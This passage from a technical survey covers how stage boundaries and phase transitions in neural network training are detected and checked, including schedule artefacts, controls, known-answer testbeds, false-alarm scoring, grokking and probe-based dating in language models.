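which rises until $t = \tau$ and then falls. The curve looks like a sigmoid that is steepest at $\tau$, where the score is 0.63. Most of the rise, from 10 to 90 per cent, takes place between $0.11\tau$ and $2.3\tau$. On an axis from step 1 to step 100,000 this covers about a quarter of the width, with a long flat stretch before it if $\tau$ is large.

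The acceleration rule of Chen and colleagues would also find a start to this "breakthrough", at about $0.38\tau$, if applied to closely spaced logarithmic checkpoints. On evenly spaced checkpoints the largest acceleration is negative, so the rule correctly finds no breakthrough.

An exact plateau falls at the same step on either axis, but the near-plateaus that the plateau rule accepts under its tolerance can move or disappear. Suppose a metric rises most slowly at step 10,000, and its slope is twice as large 5,000 steps before and after that point:

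$$\frac{df}{dt} \propto 1 + \left(\frac{t - 10{,}000}{5{,}000}\right)^2.$$

The slope against $\log t$ is smallest at about step 8,300, so the boundary moves by 1,700 steps. If the slope takes 6,000 steps to double instead of 5,000, the slope against $\log t$ has no minimum and the boundary disappears. Anyone who uses a tolerance should therefore report whether the boundary still appears when the axis changes.

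### Smoothing and thresholds

A running average makes a change appear later than it happened. If each new average gives 99 per cent of the weight to the old one, it takes 69 steps to reflect half of a sudden jump in the loss and 229 steps to reflect 90 per cent. Smoothing that also uses later values, such as the Gaussian process in the plateau rule, can make a change seem to start before it did. These timing errors matter most for studies that claim one signal precedes another.

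Thresholds can change the length of a stage as well as its position. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a network is counted as entering a phase when its behaviour comes within a set distance of an example of that phase. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.085 increased the median gap between two phases by up to 43 per cent, and the gap stayed within 10 per cent of its original value only for thresholds between 0.12 and 0.16. The gap is measured in logarithmically spaced checkpoints, so the proportional increase in steps is larger. For example, if the gap originally covered a fourfold increase in steps, lengthening it by 43 per cent would make that increase about sevenfold. Very low thresholds also excluded runs that never came close enough to the middle phase, leaving a selected group.

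Researchers can date a change by the first time a metric crosses a threshold, or label each checkpoint by whether the metric is above the threshold at that point. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* uses the first crossing of 95 per cent test accuracy, because accuracy in its runs fell below that level again long after grokking. Labelling by current accuracy would have marked those late checkpoints as pre-transition. However, one noisy value can trigger a first crossing too early.

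### Controls

Five controls cover most of these artefacts. The examples in the table test only part of what each control could show.

| Control | Sign of an artefact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Move the schedule | The boundary follows a corner of the schedule | Cohen and colleagues; Müller and colleagues (below) |
| Reshuffle the data | The boundary disappears or moves with particular batches | *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, for spikes |
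| Thin the checkpoints | The boundary moves by more than the new spacing | No clear example |
| Rerun with new seeds | The boundary appears in only some runs | Hoogland and colleagues, five seeds; Jithendrakumar, five or ten; Hu and colleagues, 40 |
| Detect on a null run | The rule finds boundaries where there are none | Xu, with control runs that did not grok |

Testing a boundary by changing the schedule requires predicting where the boundary should move. Suppose it falls at step 10,000, where a linear warmup ends, and a second run reaches the same learning rate in 2,000 steps, with both runs holding that rate after warmup. If the end of warmup caused the boundary, it should move to step 2,000. If the boundary depends on how many examples the network has seen, it should stay at step 10,000. If it depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, it should move to step 6,000,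 where that sum equals the first run's sum at step 10,000.

Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, ran a control of this kind on a 170-million-parameter model that learns by filling in masked tokens. A support probe tested whether the model preferred tokens that occur in a given gap to tokens that do not. Two frequency probes tested whether it could pick out the most common of those tokens and rank the rest by frequency. They dated each probe by the first checkpoint at which it had made 90 per cent of its largest gain. The main runs used three seeds, and one further run added a 384-step warmup. The table converts their dates from tokens to steps, and the last column assumes that the warmup was linear.

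| Probe | Main runs | With warmup | Expected from the sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 284 | 456 | 476 |
| Most common token | 572 | 468 | 764 |
| Ranking by frequency | 604 | 624 | 796 |

The support date moved almost as far as the sum of learning rates predicts, so it probably reflects learning slowed by the warmup. The other two dates do not fit that prediction, and the date for the most common token even moved earlier.

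The dating rule may be part of the reason. The probes covered only the first 864 steps, but when Müller and colleagues trained one seed for longer, the score for the most common token peaked at about step 1,100. If a run is still improving when the window ends, its measured maximum is too low, so it reaches 90 per cent of the measured gain earlier. The warmup run also had only one seed, so chance could explain some of the difference. Müller and colleagues conclude that the schedule affects the gap between the dates for support and the most common token, but not their order. In the warmup run those dates are 12 steps apart, which appears to be the spacing between measurements, so their order is uncertain. Only the ranking probe was clearly later in both cases.

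Raising the learning rate can also delay a real transition, even though the sum of learning rates predicts an earlier one. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), doubling the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 delayed a transition from about 10,800 steps to 68,350 for the largest problem size. A boundary that moves when the schedule changes may therefore be real. It is more likely to be an artefact if it falls on a corner of the schedule in both runs.

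*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) has some of the most careful controls for the training recipe. Its 139 training runs include constant-rate continuations and runs with a sudden rate change at epoch 25, and some use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. For published checkpoints with a 1,430-step warmup, it starts the analysis late enough that the five-checkpoint history used for each measurement begins no earlier than step 2,000. This matters because any statistic computed over a window of past steps includes data from the warmup for some time after the warmup ends.

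Separate seeds for the starting weights and batch order are useful because most studies change both at once. Each of the five seeds that Hoogland and colleagues used gave the network new starting weights and a new batch order. A boundary that appears in all five runs does not depend on either, but if it is missing from one run, the experiment cannot show which change removed it. The K2-Horizon models provide another test of data order. The 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models saw the same batches at every step, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models shared a different order. A bump that appears at the same step in both models of one pair, but in neither model of the other, probably comes from the data.

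Thinning the checkpoints takes no extra training. Hoogland and colleagues saved their language model every 10 steps but mostly analyzed checkpoints 100 steps apart, so they could rerun the plateau rule at spacings of 50, 100 and 200 steps. A real boundary should stay within about one checkpoint interval of its original position.

A null run should use the same schedule and checkpoint steps as the real run. One option is to take a network that has stopped improving and train it through the same warmup or learning-rate cut again. Any boundary the detector finds in that run comes from the training recipe or the measurement. The smooth null for loss curves should also be sampled at the real checkpoint steps, because an evenly spaced null would not reproduce artefacts caused by the spacing.

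## Testing detectors on runs whose transitions are known

Null runs measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Checking that it also finds real transitions requires a training run whose transition time is known. Such a run, together with its task and network, is called a testbed. The transition time may be known from theory, from how the experimenter built the run, or from a measurement the detector does not use.

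### Transitions that a formula dates

The cleanest testbed is a deep linear network, in which the task itself is a matrix that maps inputs to targets. Saxe and colleagues showed that such a network learns the directions of this matrix one after another, starting with the largest singular value. For two layers, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, small matched starting weights and very small steps, the strength $a$ with which the network has learned a direction with singular value $s$ is

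$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2\eta s t}}, \qquad t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\ln(s/a_0 - 1)}{2\eta s}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\eta$ the learning rate. The table uses $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.001$.

| Singular value | Half learned at step | 10 to 90 per cent learned | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,037 | 762 to 1,311 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 1,351 to 2,449 | 2 |
| 1 | 3,453 | 2,355 to 4,552 | 0.5 |

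The formula gives a whole curve, so the tester still has to choose which point on it to count as the transition. For the smallest singular value, the loss has completed half of its fall by step 3,013, which is 440 steps before the strength reaches half of its final value. If a test requires accuracy finer than that, its result depends on which definition the tester chose. The second and third transitions also overlap slightly, so placing a single boundary between them is partly a matter of convention.

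Multitask sparse parity, which Michaud and colleagues built from many small subtasks, has a similar solution. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) treats each subtask as a skill that the model already contains and only has to scale up through a product of two weights. The strength of skill $k$ follows the same S-shaped curve, with $s$ in the exponent replaced by $p_k B^2 S$. Here $S$ is the target strength, $p_k$ is the skill's share of the data, and $B$ is a constant that accounts for the time a real network needs to discover the skill. Nam and colleagues fitted $B^2 = 1/22$ to a two-layer network trained on one skill, and the formula then predicted when a similar network would learn each of five skills.

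In the five-skill experiment, $p_k$ was proportional to $k^{-1.6}$. If the first skill is half learned at step 1,000, the others follow at about steps 3,000, 5,800, 9,200 and 13,100. Learning the fifth skill lowers the total loss only a thirteenth as much as learning the first, so each successive transition is harder to detect from the loss.

The formula also gives a condition for stage-like training, in which the network finishes one skill before starting the next. Let $\Lambda = \ln(S/a_0 - 1)$. Skill $k$ is 90 per cent learned before skill $k+1$ is 10 per cent learned if

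$$\frac{\Lambda - \ln 9}{\Lambda + \ln 9} > \frac{p_{k+1}}{p_k}.$$

For the first two skills, this requires a target at least 79 times the starting strength. For the fourth and fifth, the target must be about 250,000 times the starting strength, because their frequencies are closer. With ordinary starting weights the late skills may therefore overlap, so a detector that merges them has not necessarily failed.

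### Transitions that someone measures or builds

In modular addition, the known form of the solution provides the ground truth. A network that has generalised represents numbers using waves of a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues compute the restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the network's output, and the excluded loss by removing them. The restricted loss falls as the general rule forms, and the excluded loss rises as the network discards what it memorised.

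In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured restricted and excluded loss in 29 one-layer transformers that grokked. They dated grokking to the first step with 95 per cent test accuracy, which ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before that date, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before it. Because these dates differ, a detector could score well against one and badly against another.

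Their data also provide a test of effective rank. In one weight matrix of the transformer, the rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after grokking, with a scatter of 506 steps, and the times of the two events had a correlation of 0.99. But they measured only from step 4,000. Before that, weight decay shrank the random starting weights to about 2 per cent of their size, which lowered the rank to about 60 per cent of its initial value whether or not the network later grokked. A detector started at step 0 might report that early fall as a stage boundary in every run.

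Toy models of superposition are small autoencoders that have to store more features than they have hidden units. With two hidden units, each feature is an arrow in a plane, and a plot of the weights shows when the arrows rearrange. Transitions in the autoencoders that Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied can be dated this way. These dates provide a fair test of the local learning coefficient or a loss-based detector. They provide a less independent test of weight statistics, which are computed from the same weights used to date the transitions.

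An experimenter can also introduce new data at a chosen step, for example by training on text without repeated passages for 5,000 steps and then mixing in text that has them. This fixes the exact step at which the data changes, but the model may learn the new skill later. The loss may jump at once, while the ability to copy from earlier text takes longer to develop. Step 5,000 is therefore only the earliest possible date for the skill, and the experimenter needs a probe to find the actual one. The matching null run would switch at the same step to text that is equally unfamiliar but offers nothing new to learn.

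### Hits, errors and false alarms

A hit is a detected boundary within a chosen tolerance of the true time. The localisation error is the distance from the true time to the nearest detected boundary, and the false-alarm rate is the share of null runs in which the detector finds any boundary. For methods that run during training, the lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the transition, which is negative if the alarm comes late.

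Hits are easy to collect by reporting many boundaries. If a detector places $m$ boundaries at random in a run of $T$ steps, the chance that at least one lands within $\delta$ steps of the transition is about

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\delta}{T}\Big)^m.$$

Five random boundaries in 10,000 steps, with a tolerance of 500, hit 41 per cent of the time.

A detector can hit every transition and still be useless. Suppose the loss falls steadily in twenty runs of 10,000 steps. In ten of them, the network also learns a skill somewhere between steps 1,000 and 9,000, but the resulting drop in loss is too small to affect the detector's output. A constant-level changepoint detector with too low a penalty cuts all twenty curves every 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to step 9,000. Each transition lies within 500 steps of a boundary, so the detector hits all ten, with a typical localisation error of 250 steps.

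It also finds nine boundaries in each of the ten null runs. If the tester assigns each null run a fake transition at the same step as the transition in one of the real runs, the detector hits all ten of those too. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run contains a transition by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 1 here, so an alarm leaves the odds unchanged.

Mehendale and Chopra tested the Fourier inverse participation ratio, which measures how close each hidden unit's weights are to a single wave, as an early warning of grokking. It raised an alarm before grokking in nearly every transformer run that grokked, but also raised one in all seven that did not. In a simpler network, it raised an alarm in all five runs with random labels, where there was no rule to learn. The alarm came at the end of whatever baseline period they chose, as it would for any statistic that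 drifts steadily.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on how difficult the null runs are. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained two-layer transformers on synthetic languages and used the formation of a previous-token head to forecast induction. In ten null runs without repeated passages, the head never formed, so there were no false alarms. Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token helps even without induction, and the same rule raised a false alarm in all ten null runs on it. Also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms.

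Few studies have enough null runs to estimate a low false-alarm rate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* gives a 95 per cent interval of 69.2 to 100 per cent for a result of ten out of ten. By the same calculation, no false alarms in ten null runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 31 per cent. Howe's combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 null runs, which lowers the upper limit to about 11 per cent if one treats the different kinds of null run as equivalent.

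Whether a run counts as a null run can depend on the accuracy threshold for grokking and on the number of processor threads. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which studies a network of 12,000 parameters, raising that threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowered the share of runs that grokked from 90 to 70 per cent at one weight-decay setting. Changing only the number of threads changed the outcome of 45 to 62 of 300 runs, depending on the threshold, although the overall rate stayed about the same. A tester should therefore label each run from its own measured accuracy, not from its training recipe.

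### The known-answer test on image encoders

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, an October 2026 preprint by Nilotpal Kakati, is the most thorough test of standard changepoint rules. It tests them on a loss of ability, which is harder to see in a training log than a gain. Kakati generated images from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, and trained encoders of about 0.7 million parameters on pairs of images with the same factors. The training objective, LeJEPA, rewards similar outputs for the two images in each pair, and its SIGReg term pushes the outputs towards a normal distribution.

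At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a linear readout of the factors. Readability is the average $R^2$ of these readouts on new images. A run counted as declining if its final readability was at least 0.07 below its peak. The onset was the first checkpoint after the peak at which a fifth of the drop had occurred. Kakati chose this onset rule after looking at most of the runs, then applied it unchanged to later ones. Nine of the ten runs with default settings declined. Among the runs in the checkpoint comparison that declined, median readability fell from 0.97 at the peak to 0.77 at the end.

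The alarm test covered 41 runs, of which 28 declined and 13 did not. Two declines began too close to the point where Kakati cut the records, which left 26 to score. The signals included the loss, its SIGReg term, the spread of the features and 21 variants of seven published measures of feature quality. For each signal, Kakati converted the values or their changes into a standardised series $v_t$ and ran three rules. CUSUM had an allowance of 0.5 and watched for changes in both directions. The other two are EWMA, an exponentially weighted moving average, and Page–Hinkley:

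$$A_t = 0.2\,v_t + 0.8\,A_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t - 0.5.$$

EWMA uses the size of $A_t$. Page–Hinkley uses the larger of the distances from $M_t$ to its lowest and highest values so far. The alarm threshold was 1.1 times the largest value in the control runs. There were four control runs for each version of the network, trained on a shape distribution that produced no declines. The first alarm in a run counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset.

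| Signal | Timely alarms, best method (of 26) | Runs without a decline that alarmed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg term of the loss | 9 | 2 |
| $\alpha$-ReQ, how fast the feature spectrum decays | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |

These were the best results from any signal available in ordinary training. RankMe, a measure of effective rank, reached 6, and the full loss reached only 4.

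The result of nine out of 26 may be partly luck. After epoch 20 the checkpoints are ten epochs apart, so a timely alarm can fall on any of three checkpoints. A single alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about 11 per cent of the time in a 300-epoch record and 23 per cent in a 150-epoch one. Kakati also chose the best result for each signal across variants, methods and two ways of standardising the series, roughly 160 combinations in all, although many are closely related. SIGReg has the best balance of timely and false alarms, but six of its nine timely alarms came from the network version with the shorter records.

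The first standardising procedure compared each run with its own epochs 30 to 60, but 7 of the 26 onsets fell inside that window, so the baselines for those runs already included part of the decline. The second procedure avoided this by comparing each run with the controls, but Kakati designed it after seeing the first results.

One signal, LiDAR, did work, but by accident. It measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions. Kakati first built the groups, by mistake, from images with the same energy but new shapes. With these groups and the control-based procedure, CUSUM and EWMA gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one alarm in the 13 other runs. The three rules can therefore find the onset when the signal responds to it. But building those groups requires knowing which factor is energy, so this version of LiDAR is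 closer to a probe than to a skill-agnostic detector.

The evidence covers one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training recipe. Kakati claims only that three standard rules rarely found the decline in time, not that the ordinary signals contain no trace of it.

### Scoring grokking detectors by threshold

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms for several thresholds, which few studies of grokking do. They record the probability that a transformer gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training sums and summarise the 100 log probabilities with 19 quantiles. In each window of training, they fit a linear rule for how the quantiles change from step to step. The signal is the residual, the part of the change that the rule does not reproduce, and it should rise when the outputs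 start to reorganise.

The test set had five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. An alarm counted as a hit if it came before test accuracy first reached 99 per cent.

| Alarm rule | Hits | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times, in two windows running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

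The first rule performs much like the useless detector in the worked example. Wang and colleagues chose the second in advance as a rule of thumb, and four of its ten alarms counted in the table (40 per cent) were right. Since 29 per cent of the runs grokked, a run with an alarm was only modestly more likely to grok than runs overall. The 95 per cent interval is 28 to 99.5 per cent for the hit rate and 21 to 79 per cent for the false-alarm rate. On a second set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms in any of the five runs that grokked.

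Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen other run. This measures how well the score ranks finished runs. Using the score during training would require a threshold that works on new seeds, which they did not find. On a related set of 22 runs, the total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98. The experiments mixed several weight-decay settings, and weight decay acts directly on the norm, so a score may separate whole runs largely by identifying their training settings. The better evidence for the residual is that small random changes to the weights disturbed the network about three times as much in windows where the residual was high, which supports using it to choose which parts of training to examine more closely.

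### Whether grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense

Some papers claim that grokking is a phase transition in the physics sense. Bi and colleagues tested this claim using the same transformer throughout, with the modulus $p$ as the system size and the fraction $f$ of all sums used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter $m$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the hidden representations along their five strongest directions to the variance along all the others.

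They used 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten values of $f$, with 50 seeds for each combination. For each size they computed, across seeds,

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

At a true phase transition, curves of $U_4$ against $f$ for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point. In the first sweep, they crossed near $f = 0.39$. In a second sweep, with six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced values of $f$, they crossed at 0.418, with a spread of 0.019.

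The second test distinguishes a transition from a smooth crossover. Near a transition, the differences in $m$ between seeds should peak, and the peak should keep growing with size, whereas in a crossover it should level off. Bi and colleagues used Akaike's criterion to compare a two-parameter power law with a two-parameter saturating curve. The power law fit better, by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second, both large margins.

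That margin is over only one saturating curve, and if the fit used one peak per prime, the second sweep supplied only six points. The sizes span less than a factor of eight. The crossing also moved by 0.028 between the sweeps, more than the spread within the second, so it may still be shifting as the problem grows. Networks trained on a smaller share of the sums usually take longer to grok, and the runs stopped after at most 40,000 steps, so the apparent boundary may partly reflect the share at which grokking takes about that long. Longer runs near the boundary would test this.

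The kind of transition is also unresolved. In the second sweep, the two largest primes gave negative minima of $U_4$, which suggests an abrupt, first-order transition. But if two phases coexisted, the values of $m$ across seeds should have split into two groups, and they did not. Either way, the boundary is a value of $f$, so it doesn't give a true transition step for scoring a detector.

### From synthetic tasks to language models

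A detector needs to succeed on small tasks, but that success is only weak evidence that it will work on a language model. During grokking, the training loss is nearly flat and one large change is still to come, so a late movement in almost any statistic stands out. In a language model, most statistics drift throughout training and many skills develop at once. The update spectrum's detections on grokking runs and POLCA's recovery of the carrying skill both come from the easier, small tasks.

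A detector can fail when only the architecture changes. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that a network without attention never grokked, even though its entropy fell well below the supposed threshold for grokking. Howe tested a forecaster that combined several signals and was tuned to raise few false alarms. Its median lead was 10,400 steps on unseen seeds of a grokking task, but fell to zero when other experiments held the weight norm at unusual values. A label-free spectral signal with a lead of 34,200 steps also failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance. It raised false alarms on new null runs, and most of what it had detected was the experimental intervention.

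Howe's small language models are a useful intermediate case. Thirty transformers trained with the same recipe but different seeds learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the seeds by when they learned induction as well as the previous-token measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. The loss threshold had a median lead of 50 steps over the transition, compared with 975 for the previous-token measure. A 50-step lead is excellent for locating a boundary after training. But the synthetic language was simple enough that learning induction caused a sharp drop in the loss, which may not happen with natural text.

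Settings did not transfer unchanged even between these models. Halving the learning rate made the interval between the previous-token alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A rule based on proportions did better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of the time to induction, and a forecast range based on this ratio contained the actual time of induction in all five runs at a new learning rate. Howe is the sole author and tested only induction in two-layer models.

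Public checkpoints of larger models cannot fill the gap. Howe found that induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five Pythia models tested, which share a batch size and context length, so there was almost no variation in timing for a detector to predict. Pythia also lacks a null run, meaning a model trained in the same way but unable to learn induction. Training a model on data with repeated passages removed, for example, would supply one, and this should be affordable at the scale of the smaller Pythia models.

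## Detection without a named skill compared with detection by probes

Nobody knows the true timing of transitions in a large language model, so researchers usually check a detected boundary by seeing whether a probe changes at about the same step. Barez and colleagues give the in-context learning score of Olsson's group as a typical probe. The score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. General competence affects both losses and largely cancels, which leaves the benefit of the extra context. A sudden fall in the score shows when in-context learning improved, but gives no information about other skills. A skill-agnostic detector responds to any change that moves its statistic, but it doesn't identify what changed.

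The date a probe gives also depends on the scoring. A detector that finds nothing also proves little, since Barez and colleagues warn that a flat loss curve is not evidence that nothing happened.

### Scores that mislead

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested whether Pythia models choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both sentences. At steps 256 and 512 the models always preferred the singular verb, so they scored below 2 per cent. Scoring each sentence separately would have given them about 50 per cent. A rule that dates the skill to the step where accuracy reaches a fixed threshold can therefore give different steps for the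 same model, depending on how the sentences are scored.

A probe may also measure something other than the skill it is named after. BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 classes of paired good and bad sentences, has a class meant to test intransitive verbs. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* points out that "go to" is so common that a model relying only on adjacent word pairs would give the bad sentence a higher probability. A low score on this class may reflect word frequencies more than grammar.

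### The below-chance dip

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a task in which a model must identify who receives something. A sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Ann", the name that appears once. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right name higher than the repeated one, so guessing yields 50 per cent. In Pythia 160M, accuracy began near chance, fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, then rose to near its ceiling. The loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

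The dip below chance recurred in all nine additional runs of the same model size, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights. The lowest accuracy averaged 27.7 per cent across these runs. The original model's accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent on prompts with new names and sentence templates.

This would have been hard to see in the average loss. At the floor, the model gave the wrong name an average probability of 0.024 and the right one 0.012. Swapping those two values would lower the loss on the right name by about 0.7, which is too little to notice in the average if such tokens are rare.

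Even the loss on these tokens may not rise. Suppose the probability of the right name grows from 0.005 to 0.012 while that of the wrong name grows from 0.005 to 0.024. The loss on the right name falls from 5.3 to 4.4, so a method that clusters per-token losses would record an improvement, although the model now gives the wrong name twice the probability of the right one.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of the model's 144 attention heads whose output favoured the repeated name, and replaced that output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's, by 0.80, from −0.75 to about 0.05. The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at the floor, giving the repeated mention 0.9 per cent of its attention, compared with 85 per cent a thousand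 steps later. Copying the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model raised the logit difference to +0.85 and accuracy to 68.7 per cent. The model had apparently learned to copy names before it learned to suppress the repeated one.

The account is strongest for three Pythia sizes, but their released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which limits how precisely changes can be dated. A separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps reached its floor at step 2,850.

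### Change behind a steady score

Conversely, a probe can stay level while the network reorganises. In ten seeds of Pythia 410M, median accuracy on subject-verb agreement under Yao and colleagues' paired scoring was 96.9 per cent at step 2,000 and 91.7 per cent at the end of training. To follow the mechanism, they ranked neurons by their contribution to agreement and found the smallest top-ranked group that was at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. Necessity is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when the group's activity is fixed at its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference shifts when the group's activity is replaced with its activity on the matching sentence with the other subject.

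These groups tended to shrink until about halfway through training, long after accuracy had settled. In the one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the verb early on, and a third head had taken over by the end. Group size fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues estimated the sizes by interpolating between powers of two, so a change from 21 to 41 is only about one step on their grid. If a weight-based detector placed a boundary where the third head took over, a comparison with accuracy would wrongly count it as a false alarm.

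Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, found a similar gap using probes of internal representations. They used BERT models trained from five seeds for two million steps, and did their own training runs to get extra checkpoints from the first 20,000 steps. At each checkpoint they fitted linear classifiers for nine language tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly afterwards. But classifiers on untrained networks scored above 60 per cent on some tasks, probably because random representations still give each word a consistent code that a classifier can memorise.

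They therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the classifier:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma).$$

The first term counts the bits due to the classifier's errors and uncertainty. The second counts the bits needed to describe the classifier itself, where $\gamma$ is a prior over its weights $\theta$ that favours simple classifiers and $\beta$ is the distribution over those weights after fitting. Suppose two classifiers each give the right label a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 words, so the first term is 152 bits for both. If one needs 800 bits to describe because it has memorised a code for each word, and the other needs 200, the totals are 952 and 352 bits at the same accuracy. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after accuracy had levelled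 off at about step 10,000.

The directions that the classifiers use also kept moving. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the angle between the subspaces at successive checkpoints was about 45 degrees during the steep phase and 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training. Checkpoints were about 700 steps apart on average before step 20,000 and about 70,000 apart after it, so the movement per step fell by a much larger factor than the angles did. Fitting a second classifier to the same checkpoint would show how much of the late movement is fitting noise.

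A statistic pooled over a whole network can lag behind a change in one part of it. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked a spectral signature in the weights of individual attention heads in two Pythia models. In the head that became the main previous-token head, the signature rose from the bottom of the ranking among heads at step 512 to the top tenth by step 1,000, as the previous-token behaviour emerged. Another spectral measure, the median over all heads, fell well below its random baseline only later, over the next hundredfold increase in training steps. The researchers found the head by examining the finished model, and a preregistered test failed to identify it before it formed.

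### Changepoints in grammar scores

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* combines the two approaches by applying changepoint rules to the scores of named probes. The researchers trained a 12-layer model on 100 million words and computed the perplexity gap between good and bad sentences for each BLiMP class. They sorted the classes by the sign of the average gap in the first and last 30 per cent of the checkpoints. They then dated the main shift in each class with a CUSUM-type statistic and with a kernel-cost search, which detects any change in the distribution of values.

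| Model's preference | Classes | Mean CUSUM date (step) | Mean kernel date (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods can give very different steps for the same class. For one class on determiner-noun agreement, CUSUM gave step 20,000 and the kernel search gave step 6,850.

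The CUSUM version tends to place dates near the ends of the run. It picks the checkpoint where the mean of all later values differs most from the mean of all earlier values, with no weighting for segment length. On a straight line this difference is the same at every checkpoint, so noise determines the date. The difference is largest at the earliest allowed checkpoint on a curve that levels off, and at the latest on a curve that steepens. About 40 per cent of the published CUSUM dates are either at step 350 or at or after step 28,000, in a run of 30,800 steps. The groups' CUSUM dates also differ partly because the experimenters formed the groups from the same curves.

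The kernel search dates all the classes to just five checkpoints, between steps 3,450 and 9,750. A search that tests only every few checkpoints would give many classes the same date even if they changed at different times. The paper infers a phase around steps 5,000 to 7,000 in which grammatical structure forms, and notes that the sizes of the attention weights in different layers diverge at about the same time. The evidence for this phase is weak because it comes from one seed and the dates are coarse.

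The direction of the scores is more informative. In 24 classes the model scored the bad sentences higher early in training and still did at the end. An unlabelled changepoint in the weights could not have distinguished these classes from those the model got right.

### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a network's internals that changes gradually as a mechanism forms, so it can change before the network's behaviour does. The standard examples are restricted and excluded loss in modular addition, both of which require knowing the algorithm the trained network uses. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually work out the mechanism in the final model, derive the measure from it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

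A measure built from the heads in the final circuit dates when those heads formed, which may be later than the skill if the early mechanism used different parts. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened every attention head at each checkpoint for induction behaviour, instead of following the final circuit backwards. It compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any head passed with those in the final circuit. The Jaccard overlap (heads in both groups divided by heads in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Two strong early heads in OLMoE had lost almost all their selectivity by the end of training.

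The below-chance dip shows the same limitation. A progress measure based on the finished suppressing head would be near zero at step 2,000, correctly showing that suppression had not formed, but it would not reveal the copying heads that were pushing accuracy below chance.

### Where stages and skills line up

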